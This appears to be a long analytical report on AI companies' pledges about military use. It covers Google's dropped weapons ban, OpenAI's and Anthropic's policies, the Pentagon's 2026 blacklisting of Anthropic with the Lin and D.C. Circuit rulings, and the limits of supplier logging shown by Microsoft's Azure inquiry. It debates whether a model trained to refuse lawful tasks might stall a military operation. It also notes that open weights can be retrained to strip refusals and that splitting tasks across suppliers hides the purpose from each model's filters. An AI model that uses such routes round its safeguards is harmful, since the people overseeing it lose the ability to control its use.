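The longer text is stronger than the slogan on one point, because OpenAI writes there that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and that reviewers may lack the capacity to assess what a system produces. It would be hard to argue that an officer who clears each vehicle in a few seconds meets that standard. But OpenAI sets no minimum review time or maximum number of nominations, so the army and the company could both claim that the reviews were good enough.

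### Broad bans with exceptions

Anthropic's policy covers target nomination most explicitly. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) mostly addressed making weapons, barring customers from producing, modifying or designing them. An earlier 2026 version, preserved by the independent archive ConductAtlas in *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), also mentioned "weaponization and delivery processes". The policy in force since 12 November 2026 goes further and forbids customers to develop or operate software for testing or operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement".

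Under this wording, an ordinary customer couldn't use Claude to list strike targets, or to aim the gun that guards the base gate, since the clause makes no exception for defence. Because the clause includes the word "targeting", an army would have only a weak argument that a list of targets is not software for operating a weapon. A separate clause on surveillance also bars "battlefield management".

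As an exception, Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. The 2024 policy contained the same sentence, which may explain how the Pentagon came to use Claude in Maven when the public policy already barred battlefield management. The contract is the text that matters for a defence ministry, and the public usually can't read it. The policy doesn't list any restriction that Anthropic would refuse to tailor.

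Meta's terms for its Llama models ruled out military uses, but in November 2024 it announced an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors. Because the exception names the customers, an outsider can at least tell who benefits from it. But it doesn't require Meta to make any further judgement about safeguards, whereas Anthropic has promised to make one.

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its policy's list of prohibited uses instead of adding an exception, though it still told customers not to develop or use weapons. The old wording had banned all military use, including routine tasks unrelated to combat. After the change, someone had to decide what counts as developing or using a weapon. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the language vague and questioned how OpenAI meant to enforce it.

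### Who interprets the text and who can change it

In all these cases the company that made the promise also decides what it means. OpenAI compares its method to a common-law system, in which decisions on particular projects will build up a body of "case law". Lawyers can use precedents because courts publish them. OpenAI, however, has committed to sharing its precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, so outsiders may never learn how it decided a hard case.

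The same companies can rewrite their pledges, as Google did on 4 February 2025. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, presents three new "core tenets" but does not mention that the ban on weapons has gone, so readers had to compare the old and new principles to notice. Google still commits to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to weigh benefits against risks. It will also consider whether a project needs custom research or only widely available technology. Google did not reply when Computer Weekly asked whether it would still limit the kinds of applications its AI could be used for.

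Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote that post and had also signed the 2018 open pledge. The two acts are consistent, since the open pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons and Google could drop its broader ban without breaching it. Anyone assessing Google DeepMind today should therefore ask about the open pledge separately.

Anthropic revises its usage policy about once a year and announces the changes in advance. *Usage policy update* (2025) came a month before the changes took effect, and the 2026 announcement came 35 days before. The company also keeps old versions online. The notice lets customers and critics object before the new text applies, though neither practice limits what the company can change.

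The table compares the texts on the questions where they differ.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it rules out | Main gap or exception | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 (dropped in 2025) | Google | Designing or deploying AI whose principal purpose or implementation is injury | General-purpose tools | No penalty stated |
| Future of Life Institute pledge, 2018 | Organisations and people who signed | Taking part in or supporting lethal autonomous weapons | Software that proposes targets to a person | No penalty stated |
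| Robot makers' letter, 2022 | Six companies | Arming general-purpose robots, or supporting others who do | Unarmed robots that find targets | No penalty stated |
| Meta's Llama terms, 2024 | Users of Llama | Military use | American defence and security agencies and their contractors | Meta may end the licence |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, in security and police work | Supporting the use of force without appropriate human judgment | Target nomination, and autonomous attacks with enough human authorisation | OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership |
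| Anthropic, November 2026 | Customers and end users | Developing weapons or operating their software, including for targeting | Tailored government contracts | Anthropic may warn, limit or cut off the user |

ITPro doubted in 2018 that the open pledge would have stopped Google's work on Maven, because people still made the decisions to kill.

### Why the companies revised their texts

Google gave several reasons in 2025 for dropping its ban on weapons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and there was a global competition for leadership in AI, which Google thought democracies should win. These are reasonable arguments for supplying a democratic government, but they don't explain why Google dropped the ban entirely instead of narrowing it, for example to autonomous weapons.

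OpenAI's argument is more developed. It argues that the balance of power may shift against human rights if authoritarian states acquire advanced AI and democracies do not. It also argues that accountable institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors". OpenAI says it also supports legislation on autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses.

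How convincing this argument is depends on whether the institutions have decided the question and on how many firms could supply the model. No American statute requires a person to approve each attack, so a company that defers to the law here defers largely to the Pentagon's own policy. A firm that refuses a contract doesn't overrule an elected government that can buy a similar model from a competitor, though a refusal by the only possible supplier would come much closer to a veto.

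Anthropic had a different kind of reason for its latest revision. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and cites Claude's longer, more independent work and misuse the company had observed, including in weapons development.

Money probably mattered too, although the companies don't say so. Elke Schwarz, who studies the ethics of military technology, told Computer Weekly that the leading firms are competing for a significant share of the financial gains from military AI.

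### What could make a pledge binding

A promise to the general public is normally not a contract, because nobody has agreed to anything in return. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that when Google published its principles, its chief executive didn't specify how anyone would hold the company to them. Several bodies of law could still give such a promise some legal force.

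A contract is the most direct way to enforce a pledge. If the supplier of the vehicle detector writes into its sale to the army that the detector must not go into an autonomous weapon, the supplier can sue or stop providing updates if the army breaks the term. OpenAI has similarly argued that its contract and technical safeguards protect better than a usage policy alone. But the army and the supplier can later agree to delete the clause, and the people living in the town have no say. A supplier that wanted to bind itself would have to give someone else a right against it, for instance by promising its road-authority customers a refund if it ever dropped the limit.

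Consumer law might apply if a company broke a pledge while still advertising it. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and has often done so when companies broke promises about privacy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle such a case. For a weapons pledge, the commission would have to show that the promise was likely to affect consumers' choices. Some people may well choose a chatbot because its maker refuses weapons work, but this effect would be harder to prove than in a privacy case, where the customer's own data is at stake. A company that openly withdraws its pledge before taking a weapons contract has not deceived anyone about its future conduct.

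Securities law protects investors from false statements that matter to them, but American courts often dismiss claims based on vague corporate ideals. Google made it a little harder to argue that its 2018 principles were too vague to support a claim by describing them as "concrete standards" and "not theoretical concepts", though its announced "willingness to adapt" helps that argument a little. An investor would generally also have to show a loss, which is difficult when the company broke its pledge by winning a profitable contract.

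A company could also write the limit into its charter, so that the directors couldn't drop it without a shareholder vote. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. That status is a weak guarantee for anyone worried about weapons. The purposes are so broad that a director could sincerely argue that arming democracies benefits humanity. Directors also have wide discretion in balancing purpose against profit, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance.

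There appears to be no public case of a court or regulator enforcing any of the pledges in the table against the company that made it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast. Companies do act against customers who break usage policies, but in those cases the company chooses whether to enforce its own rule.

### The value of a pledge that can be withdrawn

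As Human Rights Watch concluded from Google's reversal, voluntary guidelines can't replace enforceable law. In comments quoted by Computer Weekly, it also observed that Google's workers had at least been able to cite the principles when they objected to the company's projects. Such objections may achieve only a little. The workers who protested against Nimbus got a public statement about what the project was for, which journalists could later compare with the facts, but they didn't get the contract cancelled.

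A written pledge also makes a change of policy visible. Google's competitors, employees and critics could see that its policy had changed in February 2025 because they could compare the new text with the old one. A company that had never made a pledge could have moved into weapons work without signaling the change. A company may face few consequences for changing course, though. Schwarz thought it telling that Google could make such a substantial change without fearing a serious backlash.

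The main argument against such pledges is that they may delay better rules. After Google's change, Amnesty International warned that a "facade of self-regulation" must not distract from the need for legislation. That danger is real when a company offers its pledge as a reason not to legislate, but the texts here mostly contain no such argument. The 2018 signatories called on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons, Boston Dynamics asked for a policy against misuse, and OpenAI says it wants legislation. Congress would still have to decide what the law OpenAI wants should forbid.

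A revocable pledge is therefore reasonable evidence of what a company is willing to do now, especially if the company has turned down paid work because of it, as Google did when it let the Maven contract lapse. It is poor evidence about the later life of a weapon. Google's ban lasted less than seven years, and an army may store a munition for longer. If the invented army buys its own copy of the detector, an assessor needs to know which promises the supplier attached to that copy and whether they would still apply if the supplier changed the policy on its website.

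## When a government customer rejects the limits

A supplier can attach a limit to a sale only if the customer accepts it. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's language model, Claude, for anything the law allows, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security and has since moved its targeting software to rival models.

### From the 2025 contracts to the ultimatum

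In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept obtained the contract records through a lawsuit, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

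Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than ordinary customers had. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while both bans were in force.

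In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause letting the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

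Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. A better model could remove the objection about reliability, but it would strengthen the argument about surveillance because the law would still have the same gap.

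Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

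President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

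On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that these are separate legal authorities. The government had not publicly applied the § 3252 label to an American company before, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting*. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

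### A phase-out without a clear end

Trump's six-month deadline passed on 27 August. A memorandum of 5 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer had set a limit of 180 days, which ended on 1 September. The Pentagon missed both deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that on 10 September Michael said the move was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. He said that Maven, the targeting system, had switched months earlier.

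In October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But on 20 November, when CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer did not rule out other uses. Lin also cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws. The phase-out seems to be complete for targeting and other combat work, but whether it is complete for everything else depends on what the Pentagon counts as use.

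OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have replaced Claude in Maven. Michael says users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and find Grok much faster. These comments are about preference and speed, and they come from the official who led the break with Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of which model makes fewer mistakes. Michael also said relying on a single model was a mistake. The Pentagon took more than six months to replace Claude. It should be able to replace the next supplier that refuses a request much faster, because it now has several to choose from.

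### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Anthropic sued in California over the § 3252 designation, and Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim. Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Lin read this as a rule about covert acts and reasoned that a company that openly insists on a contract term isn't committing sabotage.

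By then the government had given up much of its original case. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company had no access to the model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only argument.

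Lin also found procedural failures. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but nothing in the record showed that he had. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon relied instead on a four-page memo by Michael. He was negotiating the contract when he wrote it, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

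She also held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public statements and giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's own memo said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government admitted that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity with the company.

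Lin treated the "very close" email as further evidence that the security concern was a pretext. The government could have replied that a signed contract would have removed the risk, but its lawyers told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the contract. If they believed that, it is hard to see why Michael was still trying to sign a contract.

Lin's ruling didn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept either ban. She called the department "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would have protected its right to refuse a sale but put no limit on military AI.

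### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under § 4713, so Anthropic had to file a separate case there. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed one company's financial loss against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

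The court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. This must be a slip, since she argues the opposite in the passages MeriTalk quotes from her dissent.

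Section 4713 is broader than § 3252. It covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary, and includes the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, the company's motive doesn't matter.

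The majority's practical worry was that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". It cited tasks Claude had refused for government users and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

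The evidence looks weaker in Lin's order. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Michael identified nothing that the company did to stop it, and Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection. Neither episode is comparable to a weapon failing in combat, though the Pentagon could reasonably want to avoid learning during a battle whether that could happen.

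| | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because it openly insisted on contract terms | Yes, because it trained Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to contest were enough |
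| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The wording of the statutes explains why the judges disagreed about the definition, but not why they disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, since they were considering the actions of the same officials over the same few weeks. Both views of the motive have some merit. The Pentagon would presumably have done nothing if Anthropic had accepted the clause. But a buyer who can't agree on terms usually buys from someone else, so Anthropic's refusal alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon went further.

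The majority's reading of "manipulate" is also very broad. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could probably use § 4713 against any of Anthropic's rivals. Henderson wrote that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates uncertainty for contractors.

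### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full court, to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that can reach every government contractor. The company also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's protections on notice and response, that the ruling conflicts with the court's precedents on due process, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

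Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court. The court hadn't ruled by then. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors and with civilian agencies.

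In his November interview, Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He blamed its terms of service, which he said rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's public usage policy contains such bans, but the court record shows the company had offered the Pentagon terms without most of its restrictions. Michael's explanation therefore fits the terms for ordinary customers much better than the terms he was negotiating.

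### What the other suppliers accepted

The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments. In the July 2025 agreements, the four companies took on much the same work for the same maximum price. All four agreements contain an "information sharing" clause, under which the company and the military exchange information. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge University, told The Intercept that the terms show engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". Anthropic signed one of these agreements, so her description applies to Anthropic as much as to the other three companies.

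The government heavily redacted many of the documents. It has released only one contract for use on classified networks, OpenAI's, and The Intercept is still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The public therefore can't compare the four companies' terms for classified work, where limits on targeting matter most.

Google and xAI have probably accepted an all-lawful-purposes clause in their newer contracts, because Hegseth's January order requires one. He told Anthropic that other suppliers had "never raised" its concerns. He said this to pressure Anthropic during a negotiation, so it is weak evidence that Google and xAI asked for no limits.

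More is known about OpenAI, which published its account of the February agreement. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Military Will Not Use Tech for Surveillance or Weaponry*, the company named three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It said it runs its models in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and has security-cleared staff involved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal was "definitely rushed".

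OpenAI's Pentagon contract reportedly has a weaker limit on autonomous weapons than the one Anthropic sought, which helps explain why the Pentagon accepted terms that seemed the same as those it had just refused Anthropic. The reported language rules out independently directing such weapons only where law or policy requires human control, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban that applied regardless of the law. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, but his criticism had merit when applied to the weapons wording.

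### Why "lawful" adds so little

Suppose the invented army buys the vehicle detector under an all-lawful-purposes clause and builds it into the loitering munition. It sends the munition to hunt tanks in an empty desert. No treaty requires a person to approve each attack, and the general law of war permits this one, so the contract permits it too. A contract that banned autonomous weapons would prohibit it.

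The clause would add nothing over the town to the limits set by the law of war, which already binds the army and which the army's own lawyers interpret. At most, it would give the supplier a reason to complain or cancel the contract afterwards, if the supplier ever found out what had happened.

A contract that forbids whatever "law or policy" forbids adds little protection over one that mentions only the law, because the customer can change its own policy without asking the supplier. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The contract's limits could also become stricter if Congress passed a law requiring human approval of every attack, since every contract with this wording would include the requirement from that day.

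### The case for leaving the decision to governments

Many people find it alarming that a company could decide what an army may do with its equipment. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Company limits could also be hard to follow in practice. If ten suppliers each contributed a part to the army's targeting system and each banned different uses, an officer might have to check ten contracts before an operation.

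This is a good argument for letting governments set the rules for their armed forces, but it doesn't mean every company must sell on those terms. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and did. The argument is also weaker where Congress hasn't legislated, because the rules then come mainly from the Pentagon, which is the customer.

Commanders also need tools that work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Thayer makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for a think tank that supports the administration. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

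The worry is much stronger for refusals that a company trains into a model than for bans that it writes into a contract, because only a trained refusal could itself stop a gun from firing. This might happen if the model mistakes a permitted task for a forbidden one. The two sides could have dealt with this by listing in advance what the model should refuse and testing it before deployment. The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude, though no test can rule out every unexpected refusal.

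Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because no officer should have to call a supplier in the middle of an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

### The case for letting a supplier refuse

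A company may see dangers in its product that the customer doesn't. If the supplier of the vehicle detector has found that the detector flags about ten civilian vehicles over the town, the supplier has a good reason not to sell it for a munition that nobody can recall. Anthropic made this kind of argument about Claude and autonomous weapons. A model that picks the wrong target also fails the commander who uses it, so the demand for reliable tools is a reason for caution as well as obedience.

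The right to refuse is more important where the legislature hasn't yet settled what the customer may do. But a company's judgement is no substitute for a law, because the company may be mistaken or self-interested and its refusal binds nobody else. If the army replaces the detector with a rival's that wrongly flags twice as many civilian vehicles, the first company will have kept its promise, but people in the town will be in more danger. They will be safer if the rival's model is better or if the army drops the project.

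The Pentagon could decline to buy Claude under either argument. The arguments conflict over the designation, which penalised Anthropic beyond the loss of a contract. The government's best defence of the designation is that Claude reached the military largely through other companies' products, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract wouldn't have removed it. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with subcontractors. The Pentagon could also have told its contractors not to use Claude in particular systems.

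The Justice Department's own account of the § 3252 designation makes the fear of sabotage harder to believe. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the department's lawyers told the California court that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Anyone who expected Anthropic to poison its models would surely have wanted to prevent that use first.

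### Judging Anthropic like its rivals

Anthropic turned down paid work to keep two promises, even after explicit threats. This is evidence of sincerity, as was Google's 2018 decision not to renew its Maven contract, but Anthropic had more at stake. Anthropic says the Pentagon's actions have cost it billions of dollars in business. No court has confirmed that estimate, and the company could evidently bear the loss, since it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small supplier whose main customer was the army might not have survived the same choice.

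Anthropic's promises were narrow. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare leaves the same gap as OpenAI's red line, because Claude could still rank targets for an officer to approve. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and US forces used Claude in Maven during the Iran war. The public usage policy, with its broad ban on weapons work, was by itself a very misleading guide to what the company was willing to sell to the Pentagon.

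The ban on autonomous weapons may also be temporary, because Anthropic based it on what Claude can reliably do today. The company could decide in a year that a new model is good enough. It would then have to show how it reached that conclusion, and outsiders should be as sceptical of its answer as they would be of one from OpenAI or xAI.

Anthropic's wording was still stricter than OpenAI's. The desert munition would have breached Anthropic's ban, but wouldn't breach a contract with OpenAI's reported wording. OpenAI may be better able to enforce its limits. Anthropic had only a written ban and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude. OpenAI has its models in the cloud and cleared staff involved, so it might notice a breach that Anthropic would have missed.

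## What a supplier can see and stop after delivery

How much a supplier can see after a sale depends first on where its software runs. If the invented army sends its images to the supplier's computers, the supplier could in principle look at every one. If the army puts a copy of the vehicle detector inside a munition, the supplier learns only what the army chooses to tell it.

### Five forms of delivery

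When the detector runs on the supplier's servers, the army uploads an image and gets back a list of flagged vehicles. The supplier can record the account, the time, the image and the answer, unless the contract requires it to delete them. It can also screen requests with a classifier, a second model that looks for forbidden uses. It can end the service in minutes by closing the account. But if the army buys through a contractor, the supplier may see only the contractor's name.

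On a commercial cloud, the model runs in a data centre that belongs to a company such as Microsoft or Amazon. The army then has two suppliers, the cloud company and the model's maker. The cloud company knows how much storage and computing the army buys, but usually promises not to open the army's files. The model's maker sees only what its deal with the cloud company provides for, which may be no more than monthly totals. Either company can withdraw its part of the service if its contracts allow it.

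Only people with security clearances can use a classified government network. The network may keep full logs, but the government holds them. This is why Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude. A model trained to refuse certain tasks will still refuse them on such a network. The maker can withhold new versions, but it can't switch off the installed one unless it has negotiated a role in running the service, as OpenAI says it did in 2026.

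The army could also run its own copy, on its own machines or inside a weapon. Microsoft (2025) acknowledges that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or devices. Engineers could make the copy stop working when its licence expires, but few armies would accept a munition that might fail over a payment dispute. Otherwise, the supplier can only stop sending updates, which can make matters worse. If it later discovers that the detector mistakes a common type of school bus for a troop carrier, the army won't get the correction.

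Finally, a company can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. People who download them can pass them on and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The maker can cancel a licence but can't delete the copies. OpenAI therefore had no technical way to check whether the Pentagon's drone-swarm trial, which used its open models, followed the company's usage policy.

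| Form of delivery | What the supplier can log | Can it filter or refuse requests? | Can it withdraw the product? | Who stands in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own servers | Every request and answer, if the contract lets it keep them | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Often nobody, sometimes a contractor |
| Commercial cloud | Spending, storage and services used, and content only if the terms allow | Yes, if the terms allow | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | The cloud company or the model's maker, and perhaps a reseller |
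| Classified government network | Usually nothing, because the government holds the logs | Through trained refusals, and other filters if the government agrees | Usually only future versions | Government network staff and contractors |
| Copy on the customer's machines or in a weapon | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | Through trained refusals, until the customer retrains the model | Only updates, unless the copy has a built-in expiry | The army and the weapon's manufacturer |
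| Open weights | Downloads at most | Through trained refusals, which users can remove | No, though it can end the licence | Anyone who passes on a copy |

### Why complete logs can hide the purpose

A supplier that keeps a record of every request may still be unable to tell what the army used the results for. Suppose that after a flood, the army uses the detector to find lorries on the roads around a town, so that relief planners can see which routes are open. A year later, during a war, the army makes the same request in order to destroy the lorries. The images, settings and results could look the same in both cases.

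No filter can distinguish a request for relief work from a request for a strike if both contain the same information. If 900 of 1,000 such requests are for relief work and 100 are for strikes, the supplier can either block them all, which also stops the relief work, or allow them all, which also assists the strikes.

Other requests from the same user may make the purpose clear, for example if the user next asks which missile would destroy a lorry. But armies often buy AI through an integrator, a firm that combines several suppliers' products into one system, and the integrator can send each step to a different company. One company's detector receives the image, a second company's software converts positions in the image into map coordinates, and a third company's language model receives a table of 20 rows and an instruction to sort it by the last column. Nothing in that last request shows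 that the rows are vehicles and the column is their military value. The integrator may not be hiding anything, since good engineers often give each component only the data it needs, and secrecy rules encourage this too.

The log also records nothing after the model's answer. The detector returns the same list whether an officer then studies each vehicle for ten minutes or the army's software passes the coordinates straight to a missile. A supplier that permits target lists but forbids autonomous weapons therefore can't tell from its own logs which the army is doing, and would need to see the rest of the system to find out.

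### Microsoft's inquiry into Israel's use of Azure

Microsoft investigated Israel's defence ministry, a customer of its Azure cloud, twice in 2025. The first review followed complaints from employees and the public about reports that the Israeli military was using its technology to target civilians in Gaza. In May, Microsoft announced that its staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft conceded that the review didn't cover software on the ministry's own servers, or the government cloud that other companies support.

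On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. +972 Magazine's version, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, reports that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a segregated area of Azure. Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit daily to design this area. The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July, but they don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

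Microsoft replied that it had never known about such surveillance. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all.

On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultancy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith (2025), Microsoft's vice chair and president, told employees that the investigators had used business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They didn't open anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy.

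These records supported parts of the Guardian's report by showing that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services, which is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's denial. CBS News noted that Microsoft didn't elaborate on the evidence. Without opening the files, investigators couldn't directly establish what the recordings contained or whether officers had used them to choose targets.

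Microsoft presumably had the storage figures all along, since it bills customers for what they use. But a ministry that stores thousands of terabytes could be keeping satellite images or old payroll records, so the figures were of little use until someone explained what the files contained. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company couldn't access. The decisive evidence came from leaks, and suppliers can't rely on leaks to learn how their products are used.

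Some Microsoft staff may have understood more than the logs showed. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to be told what the data was, but could easily guess because the unit had said it was running out of space for audio files. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft looked into whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters. The subsidiary's head and several managers left, though Microsoft didn't mention their departures in its final report.

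### What the cut-off did and did not undo

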